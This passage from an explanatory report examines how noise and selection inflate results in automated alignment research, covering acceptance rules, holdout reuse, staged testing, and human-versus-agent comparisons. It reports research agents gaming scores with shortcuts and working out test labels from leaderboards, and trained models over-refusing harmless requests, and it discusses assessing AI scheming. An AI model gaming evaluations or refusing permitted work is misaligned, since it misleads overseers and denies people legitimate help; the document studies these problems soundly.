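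Even so, the rule seems to have worked well enough on one task. Starting from an already good program for training a small language model, the agents ran 100 experiments and accepted seven changes, which together reduced the prediction error from 0.9777 to 0.9730 bits per byte. The seed noise (σ) was about 0.0007, so the total gain was 6.7σ, or slightly less than 1σ per change. The best of 100 equally good programs would appear only 2.5σ better by luck, so most of the progress was probably real, although some of the seven changes may have done nothing.

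### How agents divide a fixed budget

Karim and Keon tested whether language models can judge for themselves when to repeat a measurement. In their simulated laboratory, each candidate is a four-letter code with a hidden true value of at most 8.76. The agent gets 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. Each reading has a random error of about 7%, and some measurements fail. At the end, the agent names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

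For comparison, the researchers wrote three simple scripts. The guessing script re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the other measurements to test untried codes that differ from it by one letter. The informed script does the same, but the researchers also gave it the set of codes that work at all (only 7% do). The model-guided script estimates how much each letter contributes, re-tests one leading candidate per round, and uses its last three rounds to test its top four. The guessing and informed scripts had an advantage because the researchers chose the number of re-tests for them after seeing which number worked best.

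| Agent or script | Measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Guessing script | 24% | 7.87 |
| Informed script | 23% | 8.00 |
| Model-guided script | 38% | 7.93 |

All five models did worse than all three scripts, for different reasons. The three models that re-tested most chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but they measured too few. Their best measured candidate was 0.94 to 1.04 below the best possible one, compared with 0.67 for the guessing script. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as that script but often chose a candidate with one lucky reading. Its choice was on average 0.38 below the best candidate it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the script.

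The models that re-tested heavily seem to have run out of ideas. They re-tested much less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten promising untried candidates, but a summary of their past readings made almost no difference.

Re-testing the top candidates at the end helped Gemini 3.1 Pro only a little. Karim and Keon replayed its runs but used the last round to re-test its top three candidates, which recovered 23% of its loss from choosing badly. The model had measured dozens of candidates only once, and four measurements could re-test only a few of them.

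The right amount of re-testing depends on how close the leading candidates are. In this simulation, the ten best were within 0.32 noise standard deviations of each other. On two real protein datasets, they were spread over 2.95 and 6.80 standard deviations, and the best script re-tested at most 1% of the time. For an AAR, this suggests re-testing little early on, when ideas differ a lot, and more once the agents are comparing variants of one method.

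### Confirming a winner on other items

A search can also reduce selection on noise by splitting its test items in half. Under select-then-confirm, it chooses the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it beats the incumbent on both halves. Suppose four candidates and the incumbent are all equally good. Keep-if-better replaces the incumbent 80% of the time, because the incumbent has only a 1 in 5 chance of scoring highest. Select-then-confirm replaces it 40% of the time.

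However, each half is noisier than the full set. With 200 items and pass rates near 50%, a single candidate that is truly 5 points better beats the incumbent on the full set 92% of the time, but beats it on both halves only 71% of the time. The second half is also an independent check only the first time it is used, because reusing it makes it a selection set.

*PACE* instead checks the evidence after every item and stops when it has enough. It treats the comparison as a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. Whenever the two versions disagree on an item, it bets half its wealth on the new version. The wealth grows by half if the new version passed and halves if the old one did. The test accepts the new version once the wealth reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the game is at best fair, so the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however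 often the results are checked, which is not true of an ordinary significance test.

In the earlier example of a 10-point gain on 200 items, the new model alone passed 30 items and the old model alone passed 10. The wealth reaches 1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or 187, so *PACE* would accept the new model. For a 5-point gain with a split of 25 to 15, the wealth ends at 0.77, below its starting value.

This happens because a bet of half the wealth is so large that the wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the version wins 60%, the wealth would reach 20 less than half the time, even with unlimited items. Betting a fifth of the wealth would let the test accept such a version reliably, but only after about 150 disagreements on average.

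In one experiment, *PACE* started with a prompt that contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. Keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false improvements. The betting test accepted only the removal and used about 18% fewer evaluations. However, an ordinary paired test of fixed size did equally well, and removing the instruction raised accuracy by at least 57 points, which almost any test would detect. With a milder instruction, keep-if-better gained 18 points and the betting test gained 14.

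The 1 in 20 limit also applies to each candidate separately, so an AAR that tests 150 methods no better than the incumbent can expect up to 7.5 false acceptances. Hu and Tang point out that even this limit fails if the search picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the same items in every round.

### Limiting what a test set reveals

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes the reusable holdout, a method for using one test set repeatedly. The analyst can use a training set freely, while a second set stays hidden. For each question, an algorithm compares the averages on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training-set answer, which reveals very little about the hidden set. If they differ, it returns the hidden-set answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the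 budget runs out.

The method relies on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing a single hidden item can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual items cannot fit a method to them. Here

ε = 2B/(σn),

where B is the budget, n the number of hidden items and σ the size of the added noise. With 200 hidden items, a budget of 10 and noise of 0.04, ε is 2.5, so one item could change the probability of an answer twelvefold. The guarantee is then almost worthless. With 10,000 items, the change is at most 5%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes another limit: the number of bad hypotheses that the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of hidden items.

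*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a fixed step, and it rounds the score to that step. Otherwise the participant sees the old score. Small changes to a submission therefore reveal little about individual test items, so the method would have made it harder for Wen and colleagues' agents to work out the test labels from their scores.

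The Ladder also needs many items. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number required to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for a single fixed score.

Both methods assume that a submission always gets the same score on the same items, so they don't cover luck from seeds or AI judges. Suppose the step is 5 points, the incumbent's score is accurate, and a new method is equally good but its score has a standard error of 3 points from run to run. A single submission of the new method clears the step 4.8% of the time, but at least one of 20 resubmissions clears it 62% of the time.

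### Do stricter rules improve a whole search?

Hu and Tang included acceptance rules in their pre-registered study of models that rewrite their own instructions. Besides keep-if-better and select-then-confirm, they tried a sign test at the 5% level and a calibrated threshold, which uses earlier runs to estimate how good a typical rewrite is. In the simplest case, with independent normal errors, the best threshold for a single decision is

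measured gain > −μe²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the standard deviation of these effects and e is the measurement error. If the average rewrite loses 5 points, s is 7 and e is 9, a rewrite should measure at least 8.3 points better before the loop accepts it. With sixteen times as many items, e falls to 2.25 and the threshold to 0.5 points. If proposals are neither good nor bad on average, keep-if-better is already the best rule.

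The table combines their results for the four model-task pairs, with 16 selection items and 32 runs per rule. Gains and inflation are averages in percentage points.

| Rule | Changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Calibrated threshold | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
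| Sign test at 5% | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

The stricter rules accepted fewer harmful changes than keep-if-better, but none produced a larger real gain. The calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points behind keep-if-better, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2. The sign test missed most of the available improvement because, with so few items, it needs about five wins and no losses to accept a change.

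Yet the same kinds of rule helped with single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed individual decisions with 16 fresh items each, keep-if-better lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The calibrated threshold did 0.77 points better than keep-if-better in the settings where they could compare the two. Select-then-confirm and *PACE* avoided the loss but gained less than 0.1 points. With 128 items, keep-if-better gained 0.50 points per decision and *PACE* gained 0.43. Hu and Tang did not test *PACE*'s published rule over whole runs.

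A stricter rule than keep-if-better can do better on single decisions but worse over a whole search, because reusing a test set already makes keep-if-better stricter. Suppose a search makes 20 proposals, of which the first would raise the true score by 5 points and each of the other 19 would lower it by 1. On fresh items, keep-if-better accepts the good proposal 90% of the time and each bad one 25% of the time, so it lowers the true score by about 0.3 points on average. A stricter rule that accepts them 40% and 2% of the time raises it by about 1.6 points.

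When a test set is reused, the first accepted change usually has a lucky score, so most of the bad proposals that follow fail to beat it. If keep-if-better then accepts each bad proposal only 5% of the time, it gains about 3.6 points. The stricter rule can gain at most 2 points, because it still rejects the good proposal 60% of the time.

One exploratory comparison fits this explanation. When Hu and Tang drew fresh items every round, keep-if-better accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and the average real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Missing an early improvement also hurt results substantially in their study, since the first round supplied 38% to 54% of the final gain on TREC for the Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own instructions.

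*PACE*'s results are compatible with this, because its planted improvement was so large that even a strict test was very likely to detect it. An AAR that can return to any method on its leaderboard should depend less on acceptance rules than these loops, which discard every rejected rewrite. The choice of the final method matters more for such a search.

### Correcting the reported gain

If strict rules slow the search, researchers can let it run on noisy scores and apply strict tests at the end. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* does this with a final check on new seeds. Its audit also removes the agent's edits one at a time to find which ones produce the gain.

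Hu and Tang measured how much a small audit helps. After 19 rounds, they scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the nominal budget of a loop with 16 selection items. The gains reported for those loops had been 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

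An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2, so one such audit is not enough to show that a particular loop improved. The audit also adds little when the selection set is large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit. Researchers who use benchmarks of about 200 items would therefore need an audit set of several hundred.

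*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate correction called SIREN. When the search ends, researchers freeze a shortlist of candidates and take a new pool of items. They split the pool in half at random, score the shortlist on one half, and convert the scores into weights that favour the higher-scoring candidates. They apply these weights to the candidates' scores on the other half. They do this for ten random splits, average the results, and estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the items.

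The method assumes that the items are independent and that the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking only the top candidate breaks the second assumption. When this was done in simulations with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. The intervals also apply only to this shortlist, so they don't measure how much the results would differ if the search were repeated.

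In tests on mathematics and law questions, the highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value. Most of this difference comes from how SIREN calculates the reference, not from the winner's curse. Its weights were so even that a candidate with 40% accuracy counted only 1.1 times as much as one with 30%, so the reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist, whereas a developer would use the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues also picked the single best candidate on one half and scored it on the other, and the highest score exceeded that estimate by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

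### A budget for one safety metric

Suppose a safety metric is a pass rate near 70%, and researchers can do up to 150 training runs, about as many as the August study used for one fault. Before the search starts, they divide their test items into three sets.

| Stage | Methods | Seeds per method | Training runs | Items | Answers to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 100 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
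| Finalists | 10 | 3 | 30 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Final test | 2 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The ten best methods from screening become finalists. The researchers retrain them with new seeds, score them on the second set of items and choose the winner from these new scores alone. The final test compares this winner with the method the researchers already use.

The alternative is to try 150 methods once each and report the highest score. The next table compares the two plans, assuming that the methods' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. A lead is the number of percentage points above the average method.

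| Standard deviation between seeds | Recorded lead, 150 methods | Real lead, 150 methods | Real lead, three stages | Standard error of the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 points | 12.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 points | 18.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

With little seed noise, the two plans find equally good methods, and the final test mainly helps by giving an unbiased estimate of the gain. With more noise, the staged plan also finds a better method, even though it tries a third fewer methods. In the middle row, if the existing method is about average, the final test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the winner's 5.7-point lead.

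The staged plan needs 46,000 scored answers instead of 30,000. It also gives the agents fewer rounds to learn from earlier results. The table doesn't include this drawback because it is based on a fixed pool of ideas. The last 50 training runs don't depend on new ideas, so the researchers can do each stage's runs in parallel.

They can find out which row applies by training the existing method with ten seeds before the search and comparing the ten models' scores on the screening items. The final test uses these models anyway, so the estimate requires no extra training.

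## What must a claim of progress from many automated attempts show?

A final test on new seeds and new items shows whether the winning method beats the existing one on one metric. Reports of automated research often claim more, and each further claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score rose | Scores on the selection set, with the number of attempts |
| The chosen method is better | New seeds, and items that played no part in choosing it |
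| It works on other tasks and models | Tests on tasks and models that the search never used, including any failures |
| Agents do better research than people | Similar feedback, time and attempts for both, several searches and several human teams, and a final test that is new to both |

A higher score on the selection set doesn't guarantee a better method. Chen and colleagues repeated two of their searches with a filter that kept only methods an AI judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the filtered search's winner scored higher than the ordinary winner on the selection benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audits and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the filtered search's winner was much safer in the audits.

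### The weak-to-strong result

The PGR of 0.97 in the April study clearly supports the claim that the score rose. Some of the test data came from the same collections as the training data, and some came from two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Testing on data from a different source can show that a method has only learned the quirks of its training set, but it offers less protection when agents can see the test scores, as these agents could.

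Wen and colleagues also found that some shortcuts still work when the data changes. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher altogether. High-scoring tricks of this kind also worked on test problems unlike the training data. The mathematics test problems came from another source, and the code test problems were harder ones from the same collection. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

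A harder test is to apply a method to tasks that the search never used. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could tune the methods' settings but not change their components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the large model's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

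The result on mathematics is good evidence that the best method's success on the chat items was not just luck. However, both new tasks used the same two Qwen models and required a choice between two labels. If test scores guided the tuning, the new results also contain some selection bias. Two methods on two tasks are too few to estimate how often such methods transfer.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 changed the model, the data and the training system at once. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise floor, and it may be too high because it came from the best configuration the researchers tried. They suspect the problem was how they measured the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between two replies with a single token, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They did not try letting the model reason first. The trial therefore found no clear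 benefit, but it does not rule out that the method could work on a production model.

Accounts also differ on which method the trial used. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the "winning method", and Anthropic's own announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method". The technical report calls it only one of the top ideas. It identifies the method as one that estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects the teacher's labels accordingly. The method's PGR was 0.78, behind at least two other methods, which scored 0.97 and 0.93.

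The technical report is more specific, so it is more likely to be right. If it is, the researchers tried a different method in production, and the method that scored 0.97 did not fail there. The evidence for the 0.97 method comes from three tasks on one pair of small models.

### Which tests chose the August methods?

In the August study, the same hidden benchmark served as an independent check for one result and as a selection set for another.

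| Test | Role in choosing the method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per fault | Ranked every attempt | 26% to 96% of headroom closed |
| Hidden benchmark, top method on the leaderboard | None | Better than the untrained model for all ten faults |
| Hidden benchmark, larger model | Small-model scores on it had picked the method from the leaders | Gains persisted |
| Petri audits, small and larger models | None | Safer than the untrained model in almost every comparison |

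If training had no effect, the top method would beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark about half the time, and the chance of ten successes out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. The ten results are not fully independent, but nearly every fault had its own hidden benchmark, so one lucky set of items could not have produced them all. The results are strong evidence that the methods do something useful, but they don't show that the method ranked first is better than the one ranked second.

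The hidden benchmarks also differ in how far they depart from the selection set. For prompt injection, the agents optimised against tests of text prompts, and the hidden benchmark tested an AI agent using tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used other games from the same collection of text adventures as the selection set. For privacy violation, it was a section of a selection benchmark that covered a different regulation. The evidence of transfer is therefore weaker for power seeking and privacy violation.

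For the audits and the tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues picked the method with the best hidden-benchmark score from the leaders, apparently the top three. Choosing the best of three adds at most 0.85 standard errors to the winner's score on average. Some of that luck could carry over to the larger models, because they were tested on the same hidden benchmark. But for four of the ten faults, the larger model came from a different family. For instance, the power-seeking method was found in a search on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Phi model. A method that relied on peculiarities of one model would be unlikely to work on a different family.

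The Petri audits are the evidence least affected by selection, because their scores did not influence which method the researchers reported. An auditor invented new scenarios for each fault and held conversations of one, three and five turns. One model conducted and graded all the audits, so any consistent bias in its judgement could affect the results for all ten faults.

The experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 had no such independent check, because its search optimised a Petri audit directly. Its figure of 65% of headroom closed is the best of more than 50 scores on a selection set, whereas the released model's 72% did not come from that search. Anthropic describes the winning training data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training serves many purposes that an audit of ten faults does not measure. Chen and colleagues also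 warn that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

### What changed when the title dropped "Reliably"

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, meaning those with established measurements, though the main results are the same in both versions.

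The narrower title fits the evidence better. "Reliably" suggests that a new search would usually find a method that passes independent tests. To show this, researchers would need to repeat whole searches and evaluate each winning method on tests that were not used to select it. Chen and colleagues did run 30 further searches without human guidance across seven faults, but they compared the searches by their selection-set scores.

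The revised abstract also describes the human methods as "one-shot", which the first abstract did not. That description is important for the comparison with human researchers.

### Did the agents outperform human researchers?

The August study collected 30 ideas from people. Ideas that failed the capability check scored zero, but the table also shows what the best of them would have scored without the check. All figures are percentages of headroom closed.

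| Fault | Human ideas | Best human idea that passed | Best human idea that failed | Best agent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51 | 68 | 82 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10 | – | 67 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12 | – | 26 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2 | 15 | 79 |
| Power seeking | 1 | none | 23 | 41 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0 | – | 96 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0 | – | 60 |

Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, 85% against 20%, compares the average of the best methods from several agent runs with the average of all six human ideas. The gap is smaller when the best agent method is compared with the best human idea, at 82% against 51%. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. This appears to refer to the human idea that scored 68% but failed the capability check, since 82% is about 20% higher than 68%.

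Selecting the highest score also favours the agents. Chen and colleagues trained each human idea with three seeds, while an agent's winning score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. If all ideas were equally good, and the standard error was 8 percentage points for a single score and 4.6 for a three-seed average, the best of 150 agent methods would look 21 points better than it was, and the best of six human ideas about 6 points better. The agents would appear to lead by 15 points through luck alone.

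A bias of that size could explain the 14-point lead on sycophancy, but not the leads of 57 points on jailbreaks and 77 on prompt injection. But the noise level is an assumption. Retraining both winners with the same number of new seeds would take little compute and would show whether the bias explains the leads.

The larger problem is that the human researchers never saw a score. The best human idea for deception gave its learning rate and other settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. Its core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, was the same as that of the best agent method. This suggests that the agents' advantage on deception came more from trial and error than from a better initial idea. Agents could also revise a method that failed the capability check, whereas the human researchers had only one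 chance with each idea.

Even so, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.9 hours. The study supports the claim that agents with a scoring system find higher-scoring methods than experts who submit one untested proposal. It leaves open whether the agents would outperform experts who could also run experiments. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

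They also started 30 searches from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 searches without one. They infer that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both groups read the same literature, and the guided agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try. The result shows that a starting idea adds little in this setup. It doesn't show how much human judgement adds to the research as a whole, because people had already chosen the faults, the benchmarks and the rules.

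In the weak-to-strong study, the human researchers could iterate but only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to be noise. But we can't tell from it how much better agents are at research in general, because the study had only one human team and the humans and agents had unequal amounts of time.

### How many accepted improvements are real?

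Even a search that uses significance tests can accept mostly false improvements if few of its proposals work. Let b be the share of proposals that help, w the chance that the test detects one that helps (its power), and α the chance that it accepts one that does not. Then

share of accepted proposals that are real = bw / (bw + (1 − b)α).

Suppose 5% of proposals help, and the test used to accept them has 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 help and the test accepts 25 of them. It also accepts about 47 of the 950 that do not help. Only 25 of the roughly 72 accepted proposals, or 34%, are real improvements, so the false-discovery rate is 66%.

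The real improvements will also look too large. At 50% power, the true gain equals the threshold for acceptance, so the test accepts it only when the measurement error is positive. With a one-sided test and normal errors, the accepted measurements overstate the gain by about half its true size on average.

A second test on new seeds and items raises the share of real improvements among proposals that pass from 34% to 84%. Before any test, the odds that a proposal is a real improvement are 1 to 19. Each pass multiplies the odds by w/α, which is 10 here, so they become 10 to 19 after one test and 100 to 19 after two. Raising the power of the first test to 80% instead would increase the share only to 46%.

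The second test multiplies the odds by 10 again only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same items or the same biased AI judge, a method that passed the first by mistake is more likely to pass the second too.

The example applies better to the many small changes that agents accept during a search, and to any explanation of why a particular change helped, than to the August study's ten reported methods. Those methods had already come top of their searches, so they were much more likely to work than a random proposal, and the example does not imply that two thirds of them are useless.

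### What to report about failed attempts

Readers need the number of attempts to judge how much of a winning score may be due to luck. Chen and colleagues report this well for the experiment in which three teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark. The agents proposed 1,188 methods, trained and scored 453, and produced 405 that passed the checks on capability and over-refusal.

The counts for the main study are less clear. The PDF lists ten counts of attempts, ranging from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. They add up to 1,660, but the text refers to 1,601 methods. The difference is too small to affect the winner's curse, but a complete log would account for it.

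Researchers should also report how many whole searches they ran, how they chose the final method, and every transfer test they tried. If they run ten searches and publish the result of one, the published leaderboard doesn't show the selection among the ten. Wen and colleagues set a good example by reporting the method that failed on code and the disappointing trial on Sonnet 4.

Automated research makes this easier because the agents record their failures by default. Wen and colleagues point out that these logs could help train future agents and save other researchers from repeating mistakes. In the August study, the system froze each agent's write-up of its method before any results came in. This prevents an agent from inventing a better rationale afterwards, but researchers could still pick whichever of 150 properly documented methods scored best by chance.

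The failed attempts can also help correct the winner's score. Suppose the scores of all the methods have a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 6. The variance due to real differences is then 100 − 36 = 64, so about 64% of a method's lead over the average is likely to be real. If the winner scored 25 points above average, we would expect its real lead to be 16 points. A reader who sees only the winning score can't make this estimate.

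A full log of the attempts still needs interpretation, which can be difficult. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact says it still found the quality of its runs hard to judge after trying scores, surveys of researchers and detailed analysis of transcripts.

### Errors that more results do not average out

Repeating an experiment reduces random error but doesn't remove a mistake that all the experiments share. This is central to Bowkis and colleagues' argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a programme in which AI agents produce much of the evidence that the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. The programme ends with an overall assessment of whether the new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal.

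The argument holds even if the research agents don't sabotage anything. Agents trained on flawed human judgement will make mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Even if the uncertainty reported in each paper is correct, the overall assessment can be far too confident if it treats the papers as independent.

The variance of an average shows why. Suppose there are n estimates, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

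variance of the average = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as researchers add estimates, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.3, ten estimates contain as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand contain as much as 3.3. Running more agents therefore soon adds little information, unless they make different mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before the research and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 2%, about 80 times higher, and further papers based on the same assumption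 would barely reduce it.

They identify three sources of such correlation: agents may share weights, training data and training methods; human reviewers may share biases; and the research may rely on common assumptions and techniques. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model probably have more in common. A single ρ can also fail to capture the full dependence between papers, because papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated.

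The August study has several of these links, because Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and graded the audits. The ten audit results are therefore weaker evidence than ten results from unrelated judges would be. It is hard to say how much weaker unless a different model or people grade a sample of the same conversations.

### Are benchmark-scored tasks less exposed?

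Chen and colleagues reply that evaluations decide whether a method succeeds. This answers part of the argument, because an agent can't raise a rule-based score by writing a persuasive paper, and anyone with the code can rerun the test. Bowkis and colleagues likewise treat optimising a metric as an early stage of automation, in which people still set the targets and judge what the results mean.

But a flaw in a benchmark affects every method it scores. In the single-benchmark jailbreak search on HarmBench, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, methods that failed the check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Across that search and a similar one on StrongREJECT, some trained models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. More HarmBench questions would have confirmed the apparent improvement, so finding the problem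 required a different kind of test, one that measured how models respond to harmless requests.

Using several benchmarks from different sources, as the August study's main searches did, reduces this risk. Somebody still has to judge whether the benchmarks together cover the behaviour that matters, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get this kind of judgement wrong. They also expect agents to design metrics eventually. A hidden flaw in such a metric would affect all later research that optimises it.

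Success on measurable problems could still help with less measurable ones. Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical alignment research will make it possible to automate conceptual research safely. Anthropic suggests using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents for research that is harder to evaluate.

That plan depends on methods transferring to tasks where nobody can measure the PGR because there are no true labels. When one of the two weak-to-strong methods made results worse on code, Wen and colleagues could tell because they knew which solutions were correct. On a conceptual research task, the same failure might go unnoticed.
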